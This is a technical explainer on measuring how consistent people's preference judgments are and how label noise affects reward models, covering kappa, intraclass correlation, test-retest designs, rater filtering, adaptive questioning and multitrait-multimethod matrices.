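The term in square brackets accounts for some people being more consistent than others, which means that ten repeats from one person contain less information than one repeat from each of ten people. Suppose the developer expects 80% agreement and wants a 95% margin of error of 5 points. If ρ is 0.1, 47 users with 10 repeats each are enough. With 30 repeats each, the study still needs 32 users, who answer about twice as many repeated questions in total. Recruiting more users is therefore more efficient than adding repeats, unless the aim is to measure how consistent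 each individual is.

The developer should also recruit more people than the formula gives, because some may drop out. Only 29 of the 82 participants in Study Two gave all 600 answers, and Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 52 who gave at least 300. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who left, which may have raised the measured stability.

### Choosing a statistic

Raw agreement, the share of repeated questions that people answer the same way, is the easiest result to understand. But people will often agree with themselves by chance, especially if one answer is much more popular than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

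$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is chance agreement, the agreement expected if users' choices in the two rounds were unrelated. Suppose users repeat 80% of their choices between a long and a short answer. If they choose each answer half the time in both rounds, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.60. If they choose the long answer 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% and κ is 0.52. If they choose it 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and κ is −0.11.

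Kappa can be low even when users' answers are very consistent, if nearly all of them want the same thing. It is most useful when the developer plans to personalise and needs to know whether the answers distinguish one user from another. When "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels that the developer shuffles, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 2*A* − 1, where *A* is raw agreement, so κ adds no information. For ordered options such as "slightly better" and "much better", a weighted version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

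Exact agreement is too strict for ratings, because 71 and 73 would count as a disagreement. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the reliability coefficient directly. In its simplest form, with *k* rounds, it is

$$ICC = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where *MS*_W is the average variance of each user's own scores and *MS*_B is *k* times the variance of the users' averages. In the "taste for detail" example, the repeatable variance was 8 and the noise variance 2. Two rounds would give *MS*_W = 2 and *MS*_B = 2 × 8 + 2 = 18, so the ICC is 16/20 = 0.8. If every user then scored 3 points higher in the second round, the ordinary correlation between the rounds would stay at 0.8, but this ICC would fall to 0.47. A developer who uses the scores themselves, for example to set answer length, should care about such a shift. One who only ranks users can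 ignore it and use a form of the ICC that does too.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses the noise in the units of the score:

$$SEM = SD \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

In the example, the SEM is √10 × √0.2 ≈ 1.41 points. The difference between two scores from the same user contains noise from both, so its standard error is √2 × 1.41 = 2 points, and a change of less than about 3.9 points could easily be noise. Unlike the ICC, the SEM doesn't change just because users are more alike. In the group with more uniform tastes, reliability was only 0.71, but the SEM would still be 1.41.

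| Statistic | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Choices between two options | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Choices between categories that keep their meaning across questions | Low when nearly everyone gives the same answer |
| Intraclass correlation | Ratings and total scores | Depends on how much users differ |
| Standard error of measurement | Ratings and total scores, when the decision is about one user | Meaningful only to someone who knows the scale |

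### Separating real change from noise

With only two rounds, a developer can't tell whether someone's answers differ because of noise or because the person changed their mind. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how a third round can separate the two. Let *R* be the reliability of the scores, and let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the stability of the underlying attitude between successive rounds, meaning the correlation between people's true scores. The three correlations between rounds should then be

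$$r_{12} = R\,s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = R\,s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = R\,s_{12}s_{23}$$

Noise lowers all three correlations by the same factor, whereas real changes accumulate, so the first and third rounds are less alike than neighbouring rounds. Solving the equations gives

$$R = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}, \qquad s_{23} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{12}}$$

Suppose answers from neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.72 and answers from the first and last rounds at 0.648. Reliability is then 0.72²/0.648 = 0.8, and stability is 0.9 over each interval. If the first and last rounds had also correlated at 0.72, stability would have been 1 and all the inconsistency would have been noise. Converse's survey panel roughly followed the second pattern.

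The method assumes that reliability is the same in every round, that errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that the third score depends on the first only through the second. The second assumption fails when people remember their answers. The third fails when someone is in an unusual mood in round two, because they may return to their earlier view in round three. The method also counts a consistent bias, such as mistaking length for quality, as part of the stable attitude. The estimates need a large sample. With 50 users, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.83, and dividing correlations this uncertain can produce a stability estimate above 1.

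In 2009, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver used the method on film ratings. They had 118 people rate the same 100 films three times and estimated a reliability of 0.924. Stability was 0.973 between the first two rounds, which were at least a day apart, and 0.977 between the last two, which were at least 15 days apart. Since the longer gap brought no more change than the shorter one, gradual shifts in taste probably don't explain the small losses in stability. The researchers also varied the order of the films between rounds, which may have affected the results.

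### Clear and close choices

The kidney study found a large difference between the choices on which participants agreed with each other and those on which they didn't. Boerstler and colleagues measured each person's stability on a pair as the share of presentations in which they gave their more frequent answer. Study Two produced these results:

| Repeated pair | Share of all choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
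|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Stability of 86% sounds high, but this measure can never fall below 50%, and even random answers usually score higher than that. Someone who tosses a coin 20 times will rarely get exactly ten heads, and whichever side comes up more often counts as the stable answer. On average, the number of heads differs from 10 by

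$$10 \times \binom{20}{10} \Big/ 2^{20} \approx 1.76$$

so the more frequent side appears about 11.76 times out of 20, which gives a stability of 59%. With ten presentations the figure is 62%, and with two it is 75%. Stability scores from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable.

These figures are also not comparable with raw agreement. If a person gives their more frequent answer a fraction *s* of the time, two of their answers agree about *s*² + (1 − *s*)² of the time. For the second controversial pair, *s* averaged 86.4% across participants, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. If everyone had answered 20 times, two answers from the same person would have agreed about 80% of the time. Earlier research cited by Boerstler and colleagues found similar inconsistency in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8 to 20% of participants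 changed their answers.

Individual participants' consistency on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. Participants took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds over their other answers. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental selections can't explain much of the inconsistency.

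Close calls are a better explanation for the changed answers. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients in each pair were. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when this gap was larger (correlation 0.43), as random utility models predict.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The same person's models made significantly different predictions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people may change how they decide between sessions. But models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ somewhat even if the person always decides in the same way, so this is weaker evidence of real change.

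*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their choices between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. After three days, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

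Because of this difference, the researchers excluded slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, leaving 291 of 821 comparisons. The difference is in the direction the kidney study would suggest, but at 15 points with a standard error of about 11, it could be due to chance. A reward model used in a product will often have to compare answers that are about equally good, and one tested only on strong preferences may do worse on those comparisons.

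### What agreement implies about a single answer

A developer usually has just one answer per question, so it would help to know how often a single answer matches what the user really prefers. Suppose that the user has a fixed preference and that each answer matches it with probability *q*, independently of the other. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both fail to:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

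If *A* is 0.68, *q* is 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Users would then choose the option they like less in about one answer in five. The same calculation gives a *q* of 0.85 for the strong preferences in the memory study and 0.71 for the slight ones.

The formula assumes that *q* is the same for every user and comparison, which is unlikely. If users had firm preferences about 36% of the comparisons and guessed on the rest, as in Converse's account, agreement would again be 68%, but users would have no preference for their answers to match in the other 64%. If they had slight preferences in those comparisons but still guessed, 68% of all answers would match their preferences, not the 80% that the formula gives. In general, if *q* varies, the formula overestimates its average.

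Memory would also make the estimate too high, because people who recall their first answer may repeat it whether or not it was right. A real change of mind within the three days would make the estimate too low. The formula allows for only two answers, but the response scale also included "about the same". If someone preferred answer A in the first round and saw no difference in the second, the study counted this as a failure to repeat the choice. The researchers had also selected, for each participant, the 15 comparisons out of 100 in which memory made the biggest difference. Ordinary comparisons could well be closer and less repeatable.

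The small sample adds a lot of uncertainty. If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would run from about 57% to 77%, which puts *q* between 0.68 and 0.87. But the repeats came from ten people, and a correlation of 0.1 between repeats from the same person would widen the interval for agreement to roughly 54% to 82%. The result shows that single judgments of this kind can be quite noisy, but it isn't enough to set *q* at 0.8 for another product.

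### Accidental repeats in existing data

Preference datasets sometimes contain unplanned repeats. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of very similar prompts that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. When they required the prompt, the answer and the chatbot model to be identical, 44 pairs remained, with an average difference of 35 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes.

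The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to the 44 pairs, which were in the sample because their scores differed, and not to PRISM ratings or repeated ratings in general. The sample leaves out annotators who scored an identical exchange twice and stayed within 15 points, so the analysis can't show how common inconsistency is. The original search covered 683 similar pairs. If all of these had been identical repeats, the 25 non-attitudes would have made up less than 4% of them. That count would still miss some non-attitudes, because two guesses can land close together. The authors also assigned the categories by judgment, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

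The 136 inconsistent pairs are 20% of the 683, but this is not a test-retest result either, because only 65 of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts also had identical answers, and annotators have good reason to score different answers differently. The same problem probably affects a much higher figure in the appendix, where 55% of 43,933 similar pairs are inconsistent. PRISM showed participants up to four answers to each opening prompt, so matching on prompts produces many pairs with different answers.

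Even the 44 identical pairs may not all be repeats over time. Kirk and colleagues report that after the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two new answers from the same model side by side. Short replies to a greeting or a thank-you could easily be identical. A person who gives different scores to two copies on one screen is inconsistent, but may be trying to tell them apart because the task seems to call for it. To get a usable estimate from such data, a researcher would have to keep only the identical exchanges that a person rated in separate conversations, and include all of them however close the scores were.

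### Re-rating films and the "magic barrier"

Developers of recommender systems had the same problem when they tried to predict users' film ratings. In 1995, Hill and colleagues asked users of an early film recommender to rate the same films again after six weeks. The 22 who did so gave ratings that correlated 0.83 with their earlier ones. Hill and colleagues took the square root of this correlation, 0.91, as the highest correlation that any prediction could be expected to reach with a user's ratings, which is the same limit that classical test theory places on validity.

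Cosley and colleagues reported in 2003 that users who rated films again gave the same number of stars about 60% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 68% in the memory study because the two are on different scales. Chance agreement is much lower with five possible ratings than with two options, and a change from four stars to three is a smaller error than a reversed preference.

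In 2004, Herlocker and colleagues suggested that such inconsistency might create a "magic barrier", a level of accuracy beyond which better algorithms would bring no improvement. If a user's ratings vary around a stable value with standard deviation σ, then even a system that knew the stable value exactly would have a typical error of σ when it predicted the next rating. Re-rating provides an estimate of σ. The difference between two ratings of the same film contains the noise from both, so

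$$\sigma = \frac{\text{root-mean-square difference between the two ratings}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For example, if the root-mean-square difference is 0.6 stars, the barrier is about 0.42 stars. In 2012, Said and colleagues estimated the barrier this way by asking users of a commercial film site to rate films again.

The barrier limits how accurately a system can predict the ratings users enter on a particular scale, not how well it can serve them. A system could in principle predict someone's stable opinion of a film more accurately than that person's next rating reflects it. The barrier also changes with the method, since users who answer more consistently on a better scale will have a smaller σ.

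## How much noise is too much, and how to reduce it

How much noise a developer can tolerate depends on what they will use the answers for. Suppose each answer matches the user's fixed preference with probability *q* = 0.8, the value implied by a test-retest agreement of 68%, and 60% of users prefer long answers. To choose one length for everybody, a developer asks 1,000 users one question each. About 56% will choose the long answer (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The noise makes the majority look smaller but is very unlikely to reverse it, because the standard error is only 1.6 points. A developer who knows *q* can also recover the original share, since (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 60%.

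The same noise matters more if the developer sets the length separately for each user. Asking each user only once gives 20% of them the wrong length. That is still better than giving everyone long answers, which would be wrong for 40%. But if 85% of users preferred long answers, giving everyone long answers would be wrong for only 15%, and personalising after asking each user once would make the product worse.

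### The ceiling on measured accuracy

The magic barrier applies to choices as well as ratings. With *q* = 0.8, a predictor that knew every user's fixed preference would still match only 80% of single answers. A less perfect predictor, which identifies the preference with probability *a*, matches an answer when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - (1-q)}{2q-1}$$

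A measured accuracy of 74% would therefore mean that the predictor identifies the preference 90% of the time.

A model that pools many of a user's answers can predict later answers with more than 68% accuracy without anything being wrong. The 68% test-retest agreement is how often a user's earlier answer predicts their later one, and the earlier answer is itself noisy. Developers could easily mistake this figure for a ceiling on the model's accuracy.

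The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, while a language model asked to judge the answers directly predicted 59.6%. Participants' repeated choices imply a *q* of about 0.85 for strong preferences. With that *q*, the formula gives 83% and 64% as the two models' accuracy in predicting the preferences themselves, so the real gap may be 19 points instead of 13. But this *q* is based on only 46 repeated judgments. Even if those judgments were independent, the highest accuracy a model could score could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, so the reward model could be almost at its limit or 20 points short of it. The formula also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the users' errors, but both are probably more common on close comparisons.

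### What repetition can achieve

The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that the majority matches the user's preference is:

| Answers to the same question | *q* = 0.71 | *q* = 0.80 | *q* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

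In the group where 85% prefer long answers, three answers from each user would be enough to make personalisation worthwhile, because 89.6% of users would get the right length, compared with 85% if everyone got long answers.

For scores that add up many questions, the equivalent calculation is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If a test has reliability *R*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

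$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

If 10 comparisons measure users' taste for detail with a reliability of 0.50, 20 would raise it to 0.67, 40 to 0.80 and 90 to 0.90. The first 30 extra comparisons add 0.30 and the next 50 add only 0.10, so the developer should determine beforehand what reliability the decision requires.

Both calculations assume that the error in each new answer is independent. This assumption fails when users remember their first answer and repeat it. If half of the users do this, the majority of three answers is right only 84.8% of the time on average, because the second and third answers from those users add no information. Systematic bias is a worse problem, because a user who mistakes length for quality will do so in every round, and the agreement between rounds will make the wrong answer look more certain.

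The calculations also assume that all questions are equally difficult, whereas the Bradley-Terry model implies more errors on close comparisons. Suppose *q* is 0.95 on half of the comparisons and 0.65 on the other half. The average is still 0.8, but the majority of three answers is right 85.6% of the time instead of 89.6%, and the majority of five 88.2% instead of 94.2%. In the extreme case, users always answer 60% of the comparisons correctly and choose at random on the rest. The average is again 0.8, but repeating the questions doesn't improve accuracy at all.

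Repetition thus helps least when the user is almost indifferent between two answers. This may not matter much if the aim is only to give that user the better answer, because the user loses little by getting the other one.

### Disagreement between users

Developers often have several people judge the same comparison once, which is easier to organise than asking one person repeatedly. But their agreement doesn't measure how reliable each person is. Suppose two large groups of users compare answers A and B. In the first group, 60% of users always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the second, every user has a 60% chance of choosing A each time. Two users picked at random would agree about 52% of the time in either group, even though only users in the first group answer consistently.

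| | Fixed but different preferences | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same user agrees with their earlier answer | 100% | 52% |
| Two different users agree | 52% | 52% |
| Best prediction that is the same for everyone | 60% correct | 60% correct |
| Best prediction for each user separately | 100% correct | 60% correct |

If each user answers once, the two datasets look the same, and a reward model will learn the same score difference of 0.41 from both. But a developer who concluded from the 52% agreement that the answers were nearly random would be wrong about the first group. That group's answers contain no errors, so taking the majority of five users would only outvote the people who prefer B.

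Agreement with experts has the same limitation. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a system of AI annotators. The AI figure is weak evidence about current models. The human annotators may have differed from the experts because they were careless, knew less, or consistently preferred something else. If the target attitude is what ordinary users want, a consistent difference in preference isn't an error.

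To separate these cases, a developer needs to have the same person judge some comparisons twice and several people judge some of the same comparisons. If people often contradict their own earlier judgments, the developer should use one of the remedies for noise. If each person is consistent but people disagree with each other, the developer should first check whether users understand the question the same way and, if they do, consider personalising.

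### What noisy answers do to a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how noise in preference labels affects reward models. The experiment used the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which each comparison is between two chatbot answers. Wu made five versions of this training set by randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons. Wu then trained two small reward models on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

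The average margin, the amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2. Accuracy hardly changed at first. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, where the labels no longer contain any information.

Wu treats the shrinking margin as a loss of signal that does not show up in accuracy, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this pattern even if the ranking of the answers stays the same. Suppose 90% of the original labels favour answer A, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.20. If someone flips 19% of the labels at random, about 75% still favour A, and the difference halves to about 1.10. When developers tune the chatbot, halving all the score differences has the same effect as doubling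 the penalty for changing its behaviour, so they could undo it by halving the penalty.

The changes in ranking are more worrying. DeBERTa's ranking was reversed on 11% of the test comparisons at 10% corruption, and on 20% at 30% corruption. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at the lower rate, so the reversals there must have been split about evenly between new errors (roughly 6% of comparisons) and corrections (roughly 5%). Some reversals may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

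Random noise also strengthened a systematic bias toward longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 at 10% corruption and 0.29 at 30%. Length is easy for a model to detect, so the model may rely on it more when the labels contain less information about quality. If so, a developer worried about overlong answers has a reason to reduce noise as well as bias.

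To test whether the damage carried over to a chatbot's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model select the one it scored highest, and scored the selected answers with the model trained on unswapped labels. The answers that model selected itself scored 0.335 points higher than randomly chosen ones. With half the labels swapped, the gain disappeared, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Swapping half the labels leaves them with no information, so the model couldn't have done better, and we can infer little from this result about noise levels of 10 or 20%. The rising scores aren't evidence of better answers, because the highest score rises with the number of answers whichever model does the scoring.

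The effect also depended on which comparisons were mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and reversed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, close to the 44% reversed when 50% of labels were corrupted at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed 23%. This is a reason for caution about close comparisons, where people's answers are also least repeatable. However, Wu swapped every label in the selected group, while people who are torn between two answers would pick each about half the time, which should do less harm than consistently picking the wrong one.

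All these swaps added to noise already in the dataset. Wu estimates this existing noise at 10 to 15%, based on agreement of about 63% between researchers and annotators, but the estimate is hard to justify. If both groups shared the same preferences and made errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. If their preferences differed, that difference could explain all the disagreement, with no errors at all. A developer therefore cannot compare a measured noise level with the thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6%. These thresholds also come from one dataset and from models much smaller than those in most products.

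### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might try to reduce noise by discarding ratings from the people who produce most of it. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

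They first grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater they took the variance of the ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance expected if the same person's ratings had been grouped at random. They called the result the inconsistency ratio. Then they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the half with lower ratios flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios flipped 11. (Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of about 91 requests.)

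The 11 flips matter because they came from removing the more *consistent* raters, which suggests that some verdicts near the dividing line would probably change whichever half the researchers removed. Comparing the 17 flips with the number produced by removing random halves would show how much the raters' inconsistency contributed.

The half with lower ratios did differ in one respect, giving harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is tied to more permissive judgments, but people who rate near the top of the scale also have less room to be inconsistent, which could also explain this. The standard deviation of someone's ratings can be as high as 50 if they average 50, but only about 22 if they average 95.

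Other results from the same dataset suggest that the ends of the scale do affect raw differences. Two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs both averaged 6 points, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. For two equivalent questions about finding security flaws in software, which averaged 48 and 49, the figure was 22%. However, the two pairs also differ in content, and the comparison covers only the bottom end of the scale.

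The inconsistency ratio partly corrects for limited room at the top of the scale, which shrinks both the variance within themes and the variance it is divided by. The net effect can be a higher or lower ratio. Suppose a rater gives half the requests in one theme 50 and the other half 90, and splits a second theme of equal size between 10 and 50. The average ratio is 0.50. A stricter rater who adds 30 points to every score, up to the limit of 100, has a ratio of 0.53. But if the first rater's scores are 80 and 100 in one theme and 20 and 40 in the other, a stricter rater who adds 10 points lowers the ratio from 0.10 to 0.08. The limit of the scale could therefore explain part of the correlation, but it doesn't always produce one.

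A more serious objection is that the ratio doesn't compare two answers to the same question. Someone who scores five requests about animal cruelty at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, depending on how graphic they are, has high variance within that theme even if they would give the same scores next week, while someone who scores all five at 90 has no variance. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who make careful distinctions and keep those who condemn a whole theme, which would also make the remaining ratings harsher.

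Researchers could settle this by asking the same raters about the same requests twice and comparing people whose average ratings are similar. For now, developers should not discard raters based on this ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by it improves reward models. They also found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so recruiting different kinds of people would probably not lower it.

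### Choosing better questions

Repeating a question and discarding raters both take the questions as given. An adaptive method instead uses each user's earlier answers to choose the next question. The slides from Stanford explain this with a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests. For the taste for detail, it would give the probability that a user picks the long answer as

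$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U+V)}}$$

where *U* is the user's taste and *V* is how attractive the long answer is in that comparison. The information an answer provides about *U* is *p*(1 − *p*). It is highest, at 0.25, when the user is equally likely to choose either answer, and it falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. A choice that almost everyone would make in the same way reveals little about the person making it.

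The method starts from the average user and asks the question whose predicted *p* is closest to 0.5. It updates the estimate of *U* after the answer, then picks the next question in the same way. Each answer adds its *p*(1 − *p*) to the precision of the estimate, and the remaining uncertainty about a user (the posterior variance) is approximately one divided by that precision. The reliability of the scores is then

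$$\text{reliability} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{average posterior variance}}{\text{variance of } U \text{ between users}}$$

If *U* has a variance of 1 between users, the precision before any questions is also 1. Ten ideal questions raise it to 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5, which leaves a variance of 0.29 and a reliability of 0.71. Ten questions with *p* = 0.9 give a reliability of only 0.47. To reach 0.8, the developer needs 16 ideal questions or 45 with *p* = 0.9. (The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same results when applied to the reliability of a single question, which is 0.2 for an ideal one.) In practice the saving would be smaller, because the developer has to choose the first few questions using a poor estimate of *U*. According to the Stanford slides, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs, but the saving depends heavily on how poor the alternative questions are.

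Adaptive selection makes test-retest agreement misleading. It favors questions where the user is equally likely to choose either option (*p* = 0.5), because these improve the precision of the total score fastest. A user who answers such a question twice gives the same answer only half the time. A developer should judge an adaptive method by the reliability of its scores, not by how often people repeat individual answers.

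The model may predict 50% either because the data don't yet show which answer the user strongly prefers or because they show that the user is indifferent. A more general version of the method therefore looks for questions where the model is uncertain but the user can answer clearly. Suppose a user is equally likely to be someone who picks the long answer 95% of the time or someone who picks it 5% of the time. One choice then provides about 0.71 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which type the user is. If the user is known to choose at random, the prediction is also 50%, but the choice provides no information.

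These calculations depend on the model being right. If users choose by length because they mistake it for quality, adaptive questions will efficiently measure that habit. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on making decisions with uncertain preferences, also warns that tastes change over time, while standard methods assume they stay fixed. One remedy is to give older answers less weight.

For training a reward model, new comparisons are usually a better use of the budget than repeats, because each repeat adds less new information. Repeats are more valuable in the test set, where the developer needs to know the noise level and wants labels that are as accurate as possible.

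### Strength of preference and coarser categories

Asking users how strong each preference is takes almost no extra effort and may show which of their answers to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded slight preferences, but giving them less weight would waste less data. When several independent answers are about the same preference, the best weight for each is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the log-odds that it is right. With that study's values of *q*, the weight is 1.73 for strong preferences and 0.90 for slight ones, so a slight preference should count about half as much as a strong one. The estimates of *q* are very uncertain, and people may differ in what they call "much better", so a developer should estimate the weights from repeats in the product's own data.

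Merging response categories makes answers look more consistent, but it often discards information about how users differ. Suppose users' scores on a fine scale follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.8 between two rounds. Hardly anyone will get exactly the same score twice. If the developer splits the scores at the median into "likes detail" and "doesn't", about 80% of users will land in the same category both times. Yet the correlation between the rounds falls to 0.59, because the split treats a user just above the median the same as one at the top of the scale. Users near the median will also still switch categories because of small amounts of noise.

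Coarse response options make sense if users can't tell finer ones apart, such as ratings of 71 and 73. If users can tell them apart, the developer should collect the finer answers even if the product has only, say, three length settings, then average them and convert the average into a setting.

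## Comparing different methods on the same users

Some users rate every answer generously, and asking them for more ratings won't reveal this habit. To detect it, a developer has to measure the same users with a second method that the habit can't affect, such as asking them to choose between answers.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out a way to compare measurement methods in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. They also argued that a study should measure at least two attitudes, each by at least two methods. Otherwise, if ratings of two attitudes correlate highly, researchers can't tell whether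 the attitudes are related or the rating scale added the same error to both. The table of all the resulting correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### Reading the matrix

Suppose a developer wants to know how much each user likes brief answers and how much each likes warm ones. In one task, users rate answers one at a time, and the developer averages each user's ratings of the brief answers and of the warm answers. In another, users choose between pairs of answers, and the developer counts how often each user picks the briefer or the warmer one. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliability coefficients:

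| | Brevity, ratings | Warmth, ratings | Brevity, choices | Warmth, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, ratings | (0.80) | | | |
| Warmth, ratings | 0.44 | (0.80) | | |
| Brevity, choices | 0.47 | 0.09 | (0.60) | |
| Warmth, choices | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.20 | (0.60) |

The two correlations of 0.47 are the convergent evidence. Users whose ratings favor brevity also tend to make choices that favor it, and the same goes for warmth. Discriminant evidence comes from comparing 0.47 with the other entries. As it should be, 0.47 is higher than 0.09, the correlation between different attitudes measured by different methods. Ideally it should also exceed the correlations between different attitudes measured by the same method. It is well above the 0.20 for choices but barely above the 0.44 for ratings. With three or more attitudes, Campbell and Fiske also check whether the attitudes are related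 to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

The matrix also shows how much of the variance in ratings comes from the method itself. Brevity and warmth correlate 0.44 when both are measured by ratings, but only 0.09 when one is measured by ratings and the other by choices. The difference, 0.35, is roughly the share of variance due to the rating method, for example because generous users give high ratings to both brief and warm answers. For choices, the same subtraction gives 0.11. A developer who had only the ratings might conclude that people who want short answers also want friendly ones, and build a setting that few people would like.

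Campbell and Fiske report a real case of this kind, with 57 participants. When interviewers assessed people's attitudes toward their father and their boss, the two attitudes correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of each attitude correlated only weakly with a checklist measure of the other (0.19 and 0.08). The interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss had a correlation of −0.10. Campbell and Fiske found that few of the published matrices they examined met all their conditions.

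Detecting small differences between correlations requires many users. With 100 users, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.61, so the developer couldn't tell whether it was really higher than 0.44.

The choice of attitudes to measure also matters. Agreement between two distinct methods is enough for convergent evidence, but a study can only rule out the other attitudes a measure might be capturing if the researcher included them. For a measure of users' preference for brevity, a preference for simple language is a harder and more useful comparison than a preference for warmth, because short answers often use simpler language.

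The methods being compared should also have different biases. Ratings and choices are both quick judgments of finished answers, so a user who mistakes length for quality will probably do so in both. This shared bias would raise the correlation of 0.47 and look like convergent evidence. A third method that doesn't involve judging whole answers, such as asking users to delete the parts they don't need, would be less likely to share the bias.

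### How noise hides agreement

A low correlation between two methods may only mean that both are noisy. Two methods with a reliability of 0.5 and unrelated noise would correlate at only 0.5 even if their repeatable parts were identical. In 1904, Spearman published a correction for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}}$$

Here *r*_XY is the observed correlation, and *R*_X and *R*_Y are the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.30/0.5 = 0.60.

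In the brevity and warmth matrix, the correction raises the agreement between methods from 0.47 to 0.68 and the correlation between the two attitudes in ratings from 0.44 to 0.55. The gap between them grows from 0.03 to 0.13. Before the correction, the unequal reliabilities made the rating scale's effect look larger relative to the agreement than it was. Marsh et al. propose extending the Campbell-Fiske approach to use latent correlations, which estimate what the correlations would be without random noise.

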